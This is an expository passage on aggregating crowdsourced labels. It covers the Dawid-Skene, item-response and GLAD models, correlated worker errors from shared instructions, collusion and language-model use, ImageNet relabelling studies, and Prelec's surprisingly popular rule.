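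The fitting procedure usually starts from the vote shares and then alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current confusion matrices to calculate the probability of each possible true answer for every item. For "yes", it multiplies the overall frequency of "yes" items by the probability that each worker would give the answer they gave if "yes" were true. It does the same for "no" and rescales the results to add up to 1. The second step re-estimates the confusion matrices, treating these probabilities as fractional gold labels. The procedure repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, one worker with 95% accuracy who says "yes" outweighs two with 70% accuracy who say "no", and the probability of "yes" is 78%.

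The Dawid-Skene model assumes that a worker is equally accurate on all items with the same true answer, so it can handle the 80/20 job if the misleading items are exactly the "no" items. Workers then answer "no" three times as often on "no" items as on "yes" items, and with enough votes the model can learn to treat a 70% majority for "yes" as evidence of "no". But if the misleading items are spread evenly over both categories, the model cannot represent them unless someone extends it by splitting each category into subtypes. With many votes per item, it would return the wrong majority answers and estimate the workers' accuracy at 86% instead of the true 78%.

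Item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing and scoring tests, gives each item its own difficulty. In its three-parameter form, a worker with ability *θ* (a different quantity from Eckhardt and Lee's *θ*) is right on item *j* with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

Here *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty, *a*ⱼ determines how sharply the item separates able workers from less able ones, and *c*ⱼ is the chance of guessing the right answer. If *c*ⱼ is zero, accuracy falls below one half whenever difficulty exceeds ability. With *a*ⱼ = 1 and a difficulty 0.85 above the worker's ability, accuracy is 30%, as on the misleading items in the example. But on a yes-or-no question, a natural value for *c*ⱼ is one half, since a worker who knows nothing can toss a coin. Accuracy then cannot fall below one half, so the model can represent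 hard items but not misleading ones.

GLAD, a model from Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, has the same limitation for a different reason. It gives each worker *i* an expertise *α*ᵢ and each item *j* a positive number *β*ⱼ, which is smaller for harder items. The worker is right with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

In GLAD, a worker with *α* = 2 is right 88% of the time if *β* is 1, 55% if *β* is 0.1 and 50.5% if *β* is 0.01. As items get harder, *β* approaches zero and the worker's accuracy falls towards one half, but never below it. Accuracy is below one half only if *α* is negative, and then it is below one half on every item. If 70% of competent workers choose the wrong answer, GLAD will tend to treat the item as moderately hard and the majority answer as correct, and to lower its estimate of the expertise of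 the workers who were right.

GLAD can still be useful when difficulty varies. Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 Mechanical Turk workers to separate smiles of enjoyment from social smiles, which differ in the use of a muscle around the eyes. The workers gave 3,572 labels for 160 images, which two certified experts also judged. GLAD matched the experts on 78.1% of images, compared with 71.9% for the majority vote.

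Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, describe labelling as a process in which the picture itself can mislead. In the simplest version of their model, each image has a signal *x*, which varies around +1 for images that contain the target object and around −1 for those that do not. Each worker perceives the signal with some random noise and says "yes" if the result is above a personal threshold *τ*. With noise of standard deviation *σ*, the probability of a "yes" is

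$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. If an image contains the target but has a signal of −0.5, a worker with *τ* = 0 and *σ* = 1 will say "yes" only 31% of the time. The model therefore allows misleading items. Welinder and colleagues set the standard deviation of the signal to 0.8, which puts about 11% of images on the wrong side of zero.

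They also allow the signal to have several dimensions, so that workers can attend to different features. In one experiment, they asked 40 workers per image whether each of 240 photographs, most of which showed ducks, geese or grebes, contained a duck. One group separated ducks from everything else, another accepted grebes as ducks, and a third accepted both grebes and geese. The majority vote was right on 68.3% of images, GLAD on 60.4% and the multidimensional model on 75.4%. GLAD may have done poorly because it gives extra weight to workers who agree with a mistaken majority.

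| Model | What determines a worker's accuracy on an item | Can a generally competent worker fall below one half on individual items? |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | The worker and the true answer | Only on a whole category at once |
| Item response theory, no guessing | The worker's ability minus the item's difficulty | Yes |
| Item response theory, guessing set at one half | The same, with a minimum of one half | No |
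| GLAD | The worker's expertise times the item's easiness | No |
| Welinder and colleagues | The image's signal and the worker's threshold and noise | Yes |

A model that can represent misleading items may still fail to detect them without gold labels, because a lopsided vote does not show whether the majority is right. If the workers are equally able, the model's answer depends on the assumed rate of misleading items. A model can do better if workers differ in ability and the workers who are most reliable on other items vote with the minority.

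### Testing for difficulty in real crowd data

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, looked for differences in difficulty in seven public datasets of two-option tasks with gold labels. They started from the common theoretical assumption that a worker is equally likely to be right on every item. They calculated the gap between each worker's accuracy on the two categories of items (such as "yes" and "no") and took the median gap across workers. They then shuffled the gold categories among the items 999 times, without changing which answers were recorded as right, and recalculated the median gap each time. If category made no difference to accuracy, the real median gap would be similar to the shuffled ones.

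| Task | Median accuracy gap (percentage points) | Typical gap after shuffling | Evidence that difficulty varies within a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 38.2 | 10.0 | Moderate |
| Relevance of web pages to a search | 36.4 | 16.6 | Moderate |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 13.8 | 8.8 | Weak |
| Which of two events came first | 8.5 | 6.1 | Weak |
| Identifying birds in images | 40.8 | 5.8 | Strong |
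| Type of smile | 23.8 | 7.9 | Strong |
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 6.5 | 4.9 | Strong |

The assumption failed in all seven datasets, with *p*-values of 0.02 or lower. But the gaps are absolute differences, so they could arise because workers differ in which category they find easier, rather than because they share errors. The Dawid-Skene model already allows workers to differ in this way, so Burrell and Schoenebeck also tested whether difficulty varies among items with the same true answer.

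One test of whether items differ in difficulty is to rank the items in each category by their share of correct answers and compare average accuracy on the easier and harder halves. This ranking produces a gap even if all items are equally difficult, because some items receive more wrong answers by luck. Shuffling the items' identities among the responses shows how large a gap luck would produce. In ten of the fourteen categories, the real gap was larger than all 999 shuffled ones. For smiles of one type, it was 42 percentage points, compared with a typical shuffled gap of 21. For one category of sentence pairs, the gap was 24 points both before and after shuffling.

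Burrell and Schoenebeck then compared how well different models fitted the data. The Dawid-Skene model did best on sentence pairs, event order and web pages. A simple item response model, fitted separately to each category, did best on birds, smiles and film reviews. They also chose it for tweets, where their two criteria disagreed.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, reached a different conclusion about the sentence pairs. Their model combines item response theory with separate accuracies for "yes" and "no" items, and it reduces to the Dawid-Skene model when the item terms are removed. When they simulated votes from the fitted Dawid-Skene model, too many items received a middling number of "yes" votes. Adding item difficulty brought the simulated counts closer to the real ones. They found the same pattern in dentists' readings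 of about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay.

The disagreement may come partly from the methods. One of Burrell and Schoenebeck's criteria was how well a model predicted answers to items left out of the fitting, but a model has no estimate of those items' difficulty. Their other criterion penalised every extra parameter, which counts heavily against a model with one for each item. Han and colleagues compared the spread of votes directly, but had to infer the true answers, and none of their models reproduced every feature of the Mechanical Turk data well. The evidence for varying difficulty is therefore weaker for sentence pairs than for birds or smiles, where it does not depend on the choice of model.

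Varying difficulty also does not prove that items are misleading, since accuracy could range from 60% to 95% without falling below 50% on any item. The bird images give better evidence because so many workers labelled each one. *SQUARE* (Sheshadri and Lease, 2013), a benchmark for aggregation methods, reports 39 labels for each of the dataset's 108 images and a majority vote that is right on 75.9% of them, which leaves 26 images with a wrong majority. If workers were right 60% of the time on an image and erred independently, a majority of 39 would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Bad luck on hard images is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 26 errors, and many of these images probably misled more than half of the workers.

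The bird dataset was also the only one in which Burrell and Schoenebeck found strong evidence of a distinct group of experts. In most of the other datasets, the best workers were not much more accurate than typical ones. Those datasets may therefore lack the reliable minority that some aggregation methods use to overrule a mistaken majority.

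## Shared instructions, shared sources and shared AI tools

Workers can mislabel an item because of the task page as well as the item's own content. Everyone on a labelling job gets the same instructions, examples and answer options, so a flaw in any of these biases them all in the same direction. Suppose a requester wants to find photographs of vehicles and means bicycles to count, but gives only cars and trucks as examples. Most workers will say "no" to a bicycle, and collecting thirty votes instead of three will not correct the error.

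Errors that workers share can make the labels look more reliable. If workers are right 90% of the time on ordinary photographs, two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of these. If 95% of workers wrongly answer "no" for photographs of bicycles, two of them agree on 90.5% of those. A requester who sends the most disputed items to an expert will therefore send ordinary photographs rather than the bicycles.

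Quality checks that rely on the majority answer also miss errors that most workers share. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to cut the cost of repeated labels by predicting which workers will disagree with the eventual majority and cancelling their assignments before they start. In simulations on two image datasets, this removed about 35% of the repeated labels and kept more than 99.9% of the majority answers. But the simulations did not test whether those majority answers were correct, and the paper's mathematical model treats disagreement with the majority as error, which is valid only when the majority is right. If most workers misread an instruction, a system like this would tend to cancel the assignments of the workers who read it correctly.

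### How much examples and wording matter

The influence of examples is easy to see when workers write questions instead of choosing labels. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 benchmarks of language understanding that crowd workers had helped to write. For each benchmark, they found the most common word pattern in the instruction examples and searched for it in the workers' questions. On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the questions had the pattern. In one task about the duration of events, all three examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions, although workers could also have used "for how much time".

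The topic alone might explain some of this, so Parmar and colleagues also asked graduate students to write questions for two of the benchmarks, with and without examples in the instructions. Adding examples raised the share of "how long" questions from 38% to 68% in one task and the share of "what is the name" questions from 8% to 32% in the other. The number of distinct patterns fell from ten to four in the first task and from nine to five in the second. Only ten people took part, but the experiment is good evidence that a few examples can make people who work alone produce similar answers. It did not measure whether the questions were wrong, so it does not show how often examples cause labelling errors.

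Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, tested eight versions of the instructions for one Mechanical Turk task, in which workers had to find information in a picture and enter it in a required form. One version broke seven common pieces of advice for requesters, and each of the others followed just one of them. Fifteen workers completed each version. Many made the same mistake of not shortening a web address as the task required. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher when the instructions named the tools to use than when they instead made each question answerable on its own.

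None of the seven improved versions differed significantly in accuracy from the one that broke every rule, although one gap was 30 points. With so few workers, a gap had to exceed 32 points to count as significant, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects. The version that explained when the requester would reject work had 199 words, about twice as many as the others, and the share of viewers who accepted the task was 45 points lower than for the basic version. A requester who adds a sentence for every possible misunderstanding may struggle to find workers.

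Workers report that unclear tasks are common. Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017), in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, surveyed 100 workers on the marketplace CrowdFlower. About half said that up to 30% of their tasks were unclear, and 14% said that more than 60% were. Most believed that clarity affected their performance, but the survey did not measure their accuracy. Of the workers surveyed, 27% said they completed more than half of the unclear tasks they came across.

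Some workers turn to outside help, which can become another shared source of error. One worker in five used a translator on more than half of their tasks. If several workers translate the same instructions with the same program, one mistranslation can mislead them all. Gadiraju and colleagues also had workers rate the clarity of 7,100 Mechanical Turk tasks and found no meaningful correlation between clarity and complexity, so requesters should not assume that a simple task is clear.

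A trial run can catch some of these problems. *Prototype tasks* (2017) reports a field experiment in which tasks revised after a trial produced better work than the original designs. The original designs, rather than careless workers, must therefore have caused some of the poor work.

### ImageNet and the yes-or-no question

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, was for years a standard test for image-recognition systems. Its makers searched the web for images of each category and showed the results to Mechanical Turk workers, along with a description of the category. The workers selected the images that contained the object, and the makers kept those that a large enough majority selected. Workers did not know the other categories, so they could not tell whether another label would fit better.

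*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of the resulting mistakes. One photograph labelled "quill" shows a feather boa, and one labelled "passenger car" shows a school bus. Each label seems plausible until the right one appears beside it. On these misleading items, most people answer "yes" to the worker's question when the correct answer is "no".

When most workers confirm a search engine's mistake, adding votes makes the check less likely to remove it. If 70% of workers confirm a near miss, a majority of eleven will accept it 92.2% of the time. The risk is greatest for categories that non-experts cannot tell apart, such as ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier.

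In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues repeated the yes-or-no task on 10,000 of the photographs, ten from each category. They added labels from ten image-recognition models, which gave about 14 candidates per photograph, and asked workers about each label separately. On nearly 40% of photographs, workers confirmed some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label. Even when a photograph seemed to show only one object, workers often confirmed several labels.

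They then showed new workers the most popular candidate labels side by side and asked them to choose one for each object. As a group, the workers chose far fewer different labels for the main object. The one-label limit alone doesn't explain the drop, because different workers could still have chosen different labels. Much of the earlier confusion came from judging labels in isolation.

Beyer and colleagues applied a similar remedy to the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to test image-recognition models. They collected candidate labels from six models, and five workers judged up to eight candidates at a time, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each. They combined the answers with a version of the Dawid-Skene model. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs and left the remaining 3,163 without a label.

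Workers saw only 24,889 of the photographs, because Beyer and colleagues kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. This saved a lot of work but may have left some shared errors in place. Models trained on ImageNet's labels can also learn its mistakes, and their agreement with a label is then weak evidence that the label is right.

### Wrong answers and reasonable readings

Some ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label, so it doesn't follow that 40% of the labels are wrong. Calling a feather boa a quill is an error, but a photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, and any of these is a correct label. Some categories also overlap so much that there is no right choice between them, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Beyer and colleagues found that about 29% of the photographs they relabelled either showed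 several objects or belonged to a category with a synonym.

Tsipras and colleagues show how much this can distort a measured error rate. Workers found more than one object in 2,156 of the 10,000 photographs, and in 650 of these most workers chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. Image-recognition models were more than 10% less accurate on photographs with several objects than on all photographs when only the ImageNet label counted as correct. The gap almost disappeared when the label of any object in the photograph counted.

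The same thing can happen when a requester measures error correlation between workers. If the gold label allows only one reading of an ambiguous question, everyone who takes another reasonable reading is marked wrong on the same items. Their errors will look strongly correlated, even though nobody has misjudged a photograph. For example, the workers who say "no" to bicycles know what a bicycle is, but the requester never told them that it counts as a vehicle.

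Showing workers the competing answers together, and letting them choose more than one, helps to distinguish ambiguous questions from shared mistakes. Workers who said that a photograph shows a monitor will usually also accept "keyboard", but those who confirmed "quill" are likely to drop it when they see "feather boa". If a question really is ambiguous, more votes only show which reading is more popular, and the requester still has to decide which one they meant.

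### Workers who talk, copy or hold several accounts

Even if the task page is perfect, workers may share information that the requester never gave them. Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) mapped communication between Mechanical Turk workers in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*. In a task that paid $1, each worker chose a nickname, exchanged nicknames with workers they knew, and used them to add links to a map of the network. Of the 10,354 participants, 1,389 (13.4%) had a link to at least one other worker, and they reported 5,268 links. About 90% of the links were between people who communicated through online forums.

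If a requester picked workers at random from this group, people labelling the same item would rarely be in direct contact. Of the about 53.6 million possible pairs of workers, roughly one in 10,000 is linked. With ten labellers per item, fewer than one item in 200 would have a linked pair.

Workers tell one another about tasks that are enjoyable or pay well, so, as Burrell and Schoenebeck point out, the people who do a task are not a random sample of the workforce. Yin and colleagues found that, among connected users of one Reddit forum, two workers who did the task on the same day had an average 4.9% chance of being linked, compared with 0.5% for two who did it on different days. Ten such workers who did the task on the same day would have about two links among them.

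The network may also understate how widely one tip can spread. Among the participants, 59.1% used at least one forum, where a single post can give the same advice to many readers who would never report a link to its author. The most common topic workers reported discussing was which tasks were available. Yin and colleagues did not examine whether workers who communicated made the same mistakes.

Communication can also improve the work. *Working in Pairs* (2018) reports experiments in which workers who could communicate with a peer produced significantly better work than those who worked alone. A peer may correct a worker who misunderstands the instructions. Communication can therefore raise individual accuracy while making the remaining errors more alike, and the majority vote improves only if the first effect is larger.

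*Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) studied workers who copied one another simply to avoid doing the work. An e-commerce company supplied product ratings from 123 people, 36 of whom had admitted to colluding in about six groups. The copiers often changed the ratings slightly to hide the copying. Product ratings have no correct answer, but the copying still distorted the results. It shifted the average rating by at least 5.33% on half of the 20 tasks, and by 17.94% on one. The sample contained an unusually high share of colluders, so it does not show how common collusion is.

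Copied answers can reduce the effective number of ratings by more than the number of copies. Suppose 36 of 123 people worked in six groups of six, and each group submitted identical ratings. The other 87 people each contribute one independent rating, while each group contributes one rating with six times the weight. The effective number of ratings is 123²/(87 + 6 × 6²), or about 50. If the requester finds the groups and counts each as one person, the effective number rises to 93.

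One person with several accounts has the same effect as a group of copiers. If three of the five votes on an item come from one person's accounts, that person decides the label. Song, Liu and Zhang, in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, warn that most methods for inferring correct labels assume that workers are independent and are vulnerable to collusion. A method that trusts workers more when they agree with others may even give copiers extra weight.

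### Answers from the same language model

Workers who have never met can also submit the same mistake because they gave the task to the same language model. In an early study of this practice, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they asked to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a classifier that identified machine-written text.

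In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a model for a summarising task when given no instructions about model use. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. Summaries written with a model were of high quality but resembled one another.

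Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) found a similar level of use in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*. Of the participants they surveyed from an online research platform, 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. This figure is self-reported, and some participants may not have wanted to admit using a model. They also found that model-written answers were more alike than answers people had written before ChatGPT existed.

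These studies measured how much workers used AI and how similar the resulting text was, but not how correlated the workers' errors were. Their figures may not apply to labelling either, because workers save much more time by having a model write a summary than by having it choose "yes" or "no".

Treating the language model as the leader in the opinion-leader model shows roughly how workers' use of it could affect a vote. If workers and the language model are each 80% accurate, a large crowd's vote repeats the language model's mistakes once more than 37.5% of answers come from it. That threshold is within Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West's range for such use.

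A model that is more accurate than the workers can improve their individual answers and still make the majority vote less accurate. Suppose workers are right 80% of the time on their own, the model is right 95% of the time, and workers submit the model's answer 40% of the time. Suppose too that the model always gives the same answer to the same item, and that its mistakes are independent of the workers' own.

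| Votes per item | Majority right, no AI use | Majority right, 40% of answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 96.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 95.0% |

A requester who buys three votes per item benefits from workers' use of AI, but one who buys eleven gets more than twice as many wrong labels as without it. When the model is wrong, the correct answer gets 48% of the votes on average, because 40% of the votes repeat the model's mistake and some of the other workers make their own. Using different models reduces the damage to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

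### How to find the shared cause

Instructions are the easiest cause to test, because the requester controls them. In a split-instruction test, the requester writes two or more versions of the task that are meant to have the same correct answers, and randomly assigns workers to them. The versions can differ in wording, examples or answer options, but all groups label the same items. If most workers call a bicycle a vehicle under one version but not under the other, the majority answer depends on the instructions.

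The test does not require gold labels, but without them the requester cannot tell which version is right. It also requires many more workers than Wu and Quinn had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, a requester needs about 290 independent answers per version. If the requester tests 1,000 items separately at that level, about 50 may appear to depend on the wording by chance, so the flagged items are worth retesting with new workers.

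With gold labels, the same design can show how much of the error correlation comes from the instructions. The requester calculates the correlation separately for pairs of workers who read the same version and pairs who read different versions. If these are 0.30 and 0.18, the wording accounts for about 0.12. The remaining 0.18 could come from hard items, common misconceptions or a flaw in both versions. Requesters could start by varying the examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a large and varied pool.

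To detect communication between workers, the requester can ask them how they found the task and record when they started. If two workers who came from the same forum within an hour of each other share more errors than two who arrived separately, they may have seen the same tip. Workers from the same forum may also have similar backgrounds, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised test. Releasing the task in small batches, and drawing each item's workers from different batches, makes it less likely that one forum post will reach everyone working on an item.

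Detecting copying requires comparing individual workers' records. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues subtracted each task's average rating from the workers' ratings, measured how similar the remaining scores were for each pair of workers, and flagged the pairs above a fixed threshold. This identified colluders with 93.5% accuracy in the company's data, and correcting for the colluding groups reduced the largest shift in an average from 17.94% to 2.85%. The method can also detect one person using several accounts, because it flags similar answers regardless of who controls the accounts.

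KhudaBukhsh and colleagues caution that their method suits opinions better than questions with a correct answer, since two good workers will agree because both are right. On labelling tasks, shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, especially when there are many wrong options and few other workers chose the same one. A requester should compare each pair of workers with other pairs on the same items, because a misleading item will produce matching mistakes without any copying.

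A requester can look for AI use by running the items through popular language models and checking whether some workers repeat the models' mistakes unusually often. Items that people find easy but a model gets wrong are the most useful, although they need regular replacement as models improve. Keystroke and paste records can add evidence, but they miss workers who read an answer on another screen and click the matching option.

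The requester can also run a randomised test by disabling copying for a random half of the workers and comparing the error correlation in the two groups. If the correlation is lower in the group with copying disabled, AI use is a likely cause, especially if the errors missing from that group are ones that a popular model makes. Comparing accuracy alone could hide the problem, because workers who paste answers from a good model may have the highest accuracy.

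## Common misconceptions and questions on which most people are wrong

A requester can rewrite confusing instructions and disable copying, but workers also bring false beliefs to the task. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg.

Careful people also make the mistake of thinking that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If all they know is that it is a large and historically important city in the state, that is a reasonable guess, and thinking harder about the same facts leads to the same answer. Workers who answer correctly probably know one more fact, that the capital is Harrisburg, but a majority vote gives them no extra weight. If two thirds of workers share the misconception, the majority in a group of eleven will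 be wrong 88% of the time, even if the workers haven't communicated.

The size of the majority is not a reliable sign of whether the answer is wrong. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared majority size with accuracy in nine domains and found that the relationship took many different forms. A requester therefore cannot assume that a 70% majority is as likely to be correct in one job as in another.

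### Confidence follows the popular answer

Asking workers how sure they are and giving confident answers more weight helps if the people who know the truth are more confident than those who share a misconception. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found that higher confidence went with correct answers on questions most people got right, but with wrong answers on questions most people got wrong.

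Koriat proposes that people answer a two-option question by calling some relevant considerations to mind and choosing the option that most of them favour. The more the considerations agree, the more confident people feel. Since everyone draws on much the same pool, the popular answer also tends to be the one people feel surest about.

Suppose people are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. Each person thinks of five considerations from a pool in which 70% favour Sydney. About 84% of people will then choose Sydney, and an average of 77% of their considerations will support that choice. The 16% who correctly choose Canberra will feel less sure, because an average of only 64% of their considerations will support it.

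Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested what happens when a group trusts its most confident member. In the first study, 38 people worked alone, judging which of two briefly shown displays contained an odd item. Koriat then paired their results and used the more confident person's answer on each trial, after adjusting for differences in people's general confidence. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the more accurate member of each pair. Using the most confident answer from groups of three raised the figure to 71.9%.

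Another study asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and deliberately included many pairs that mislead most people. Trusting the more confident person helped on ordinary pairs and hurt on misleading ones:

| Items | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

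A requester would do best to trust the less confident person on the misleading items, but would first have to know which items are misleading. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, quoted in The Psychologist, said an important question for future research is whether any cues could identify them in advance.

### Football fans and point spreads

People can hold on to a shared intuition even after a warning and a season of experience. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had American football fans bet more than $20,000 on professional games over a season. The fans bet against a point spread, the number of points by which the stronger team (the favourite) is expected to beat the weaker one (the underdog). If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favourite pays only if that team wins by more than seven.

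The University of Chicago's *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010) reports that bettors predicted favourites 89% of the time, even though the experimenters had raised the spreads to make underdogs better bets. When told that the spreads had gone up, bettors still predicted favourites 83% of the time. The bias towards favourites also grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues think that how bettors explained their wins and losses encouraged them to keep trusting their intuition.

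Weighting these bets by confidence would probably have made the result worse. Simmons and Nelson (2006), in *Intuitive Confidence*, argue that people are confident in intuitive answers because those answers come to mind easily. In the betting experiment, changing the question worked better. When fans estimated the point difference between the teams instead of choosing a side against the spread, their predictions were unbiased. The crowd had useful knowledge about the games that the original question did not elicit.

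### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec and colleagues propose asking each person for their answer and for the percentage of other people they expect to give each answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who think it is expect almost everyone to agree with them. People who know it isn't expect to be in the minority, because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the share of "yes" votes, so the rule picks "no".

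Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with ideal voters who reason perfectly about probabilities. Suppose everyone knows that 20 people in 21 would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and that two thirds would say "yes" if it were not. Before consulting their own memory, everyone thinks there is a 7/12 chance that it is the capital. Someone whose memory suggests "yes" then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

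$$P(\text{capital}\mid\text{yes}) = \frac{\tfrac{7}{12}\times\tfrac{20}{21}}{\tfrac{7}{12}\times\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac{5}{12}\times\tfrac{2}{3}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

This person predicts that the share of "yes" votes will be 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 86%. By the same method, someone who votes "no" is 5/6 sure that Philadelphia is not the capital, and predicts 71%. Since two thirds of people vote "yes", the average prediction is 81%. The actual share is only 67%, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

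The second question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Here everyone starts with a one-third chance that it is the capital, and knows that two thirds of people would say "yes" if it were and one sixth if it were not. The votes and confidence levels are the same as for Philadelphia, but the predictions differ:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
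| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" share predicted by "yes" voters | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" share predicted by "no" voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

A method that uses only votes and confidence would have to give the same answer to both questions, so it would get one of them wrong.

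### What the proof assumes

The proof for two options has two steps. Let *v* be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and *u* the share who would vote for that answer if it were wrong. People vote for an answer when their evidence favours it, so *v* is greater than *u*. Someone who gives the correct answer a probability of *c* predicts that its share of the vote will be

$$c\,v+(1-c)\,u$$

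A person's prediction for the correct answer is less than *v* unless they are certain of that answer, so the average prediction is too low as long as some people are unsure or wrong.

Like Condorcet's theorem, the proof requires people's evidence to be independent given the true answer. It does not require most people to be right, but they must all start from the same probabilities, know how others would vote if each answer were true, and apply Bayes' rule correctly. The proof also assumes honest replies and an unlimited number of voters.

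The surprisingly popular rule can work well with only a few ideal voters. With five, it would be right 87% of the time on the Philadelphia question, compared with 21% for a majority vote. On the Columbia question, it would be right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

The rule also works if people predict only how others would vote in the situation they think more likely, without allowing for the chance that they are wrong. People who find the prediction too difficult may say 50%, which moves the result towards the majority answer. In the Philadelphia example, the rule would still pick "no" if fewer than 46% of people did this, assuming that "yes" and "no" voters were equally likely to do so.

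Overestimating agreement is more dangerous. If 90% of workers label an easy item correctly, but workers on average predict that 95% will, the rule picks the wrong answer. When most items are easy, the rule could therefore introduce more errors than it removes.

The rule also works only if someone in the group knows the truth. If only one worker in 20 does and the rest share the misconception, 77% of groups of five and 36% of groups of 20 will contain no correct vote. If nobody has any relevant evidence, any gap between votes and accurate predictions is due to chance. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can do no better than the evidence people have, which may be misleading.

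### Gains over majority and confidence-weighted votes

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of students and other volunteers judged whether the largest city in each American state was its capital. Mechanical Turk workers answered general-knowledge questions, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority vote.

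On the items where the researchers also measured confidence, the rule made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could be due to chance. By these figures, confidence weighting removed about 15% of the majority's errors, so it can be useful even though it fails on some misconceptions.

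The gain was largest on state capitals, where the rule cut errors by 48%. The rule suits these questions unusually well because each one names the state's largest city, which people can mistake for the capital, as they do with Philadelphia. Most labelling jobs probably contain fewer such misleading questions.

The artworks show how a belief that is true in general can lead voters to the wrong answer. People know that expensive works are rare, so they hesitate to call a given work expensive. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly saying that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

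The Mechanical Turk result, the most relevant to crowdsourcing, was weaker. The 39 workers answered 80 true-or-false questions, chosen so that the majority would be wrong on about half. The rule cut errors by only 14%. The workers' average prediction of the vote was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When predictions are close to 50%, the rule seldom overturns the majority.

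### Later tests on sport and elections

Predicting future events is a harder test, because no voter can already know the answer. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, applied the rule to predictions by Mechanical Turk workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about American football. They first reported that it did better than every alternative, predicting 174 of the season's 256 games correctly. After finding a coding error, they lowered the figure to 170 in their *Corrigendum* and described the rule as slightly worse than a majority vote.

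A small difference can be enough for the rule to overturn a large majority. In one example, only 22% of voters expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but voters had predicted, on average, that 20% would. The rule therefore picked the Browns, and the Steelers won. Even with 100 independent voters, a 22% share would have a standard error of about four percentage points, so a two-point gap is weak evidence.

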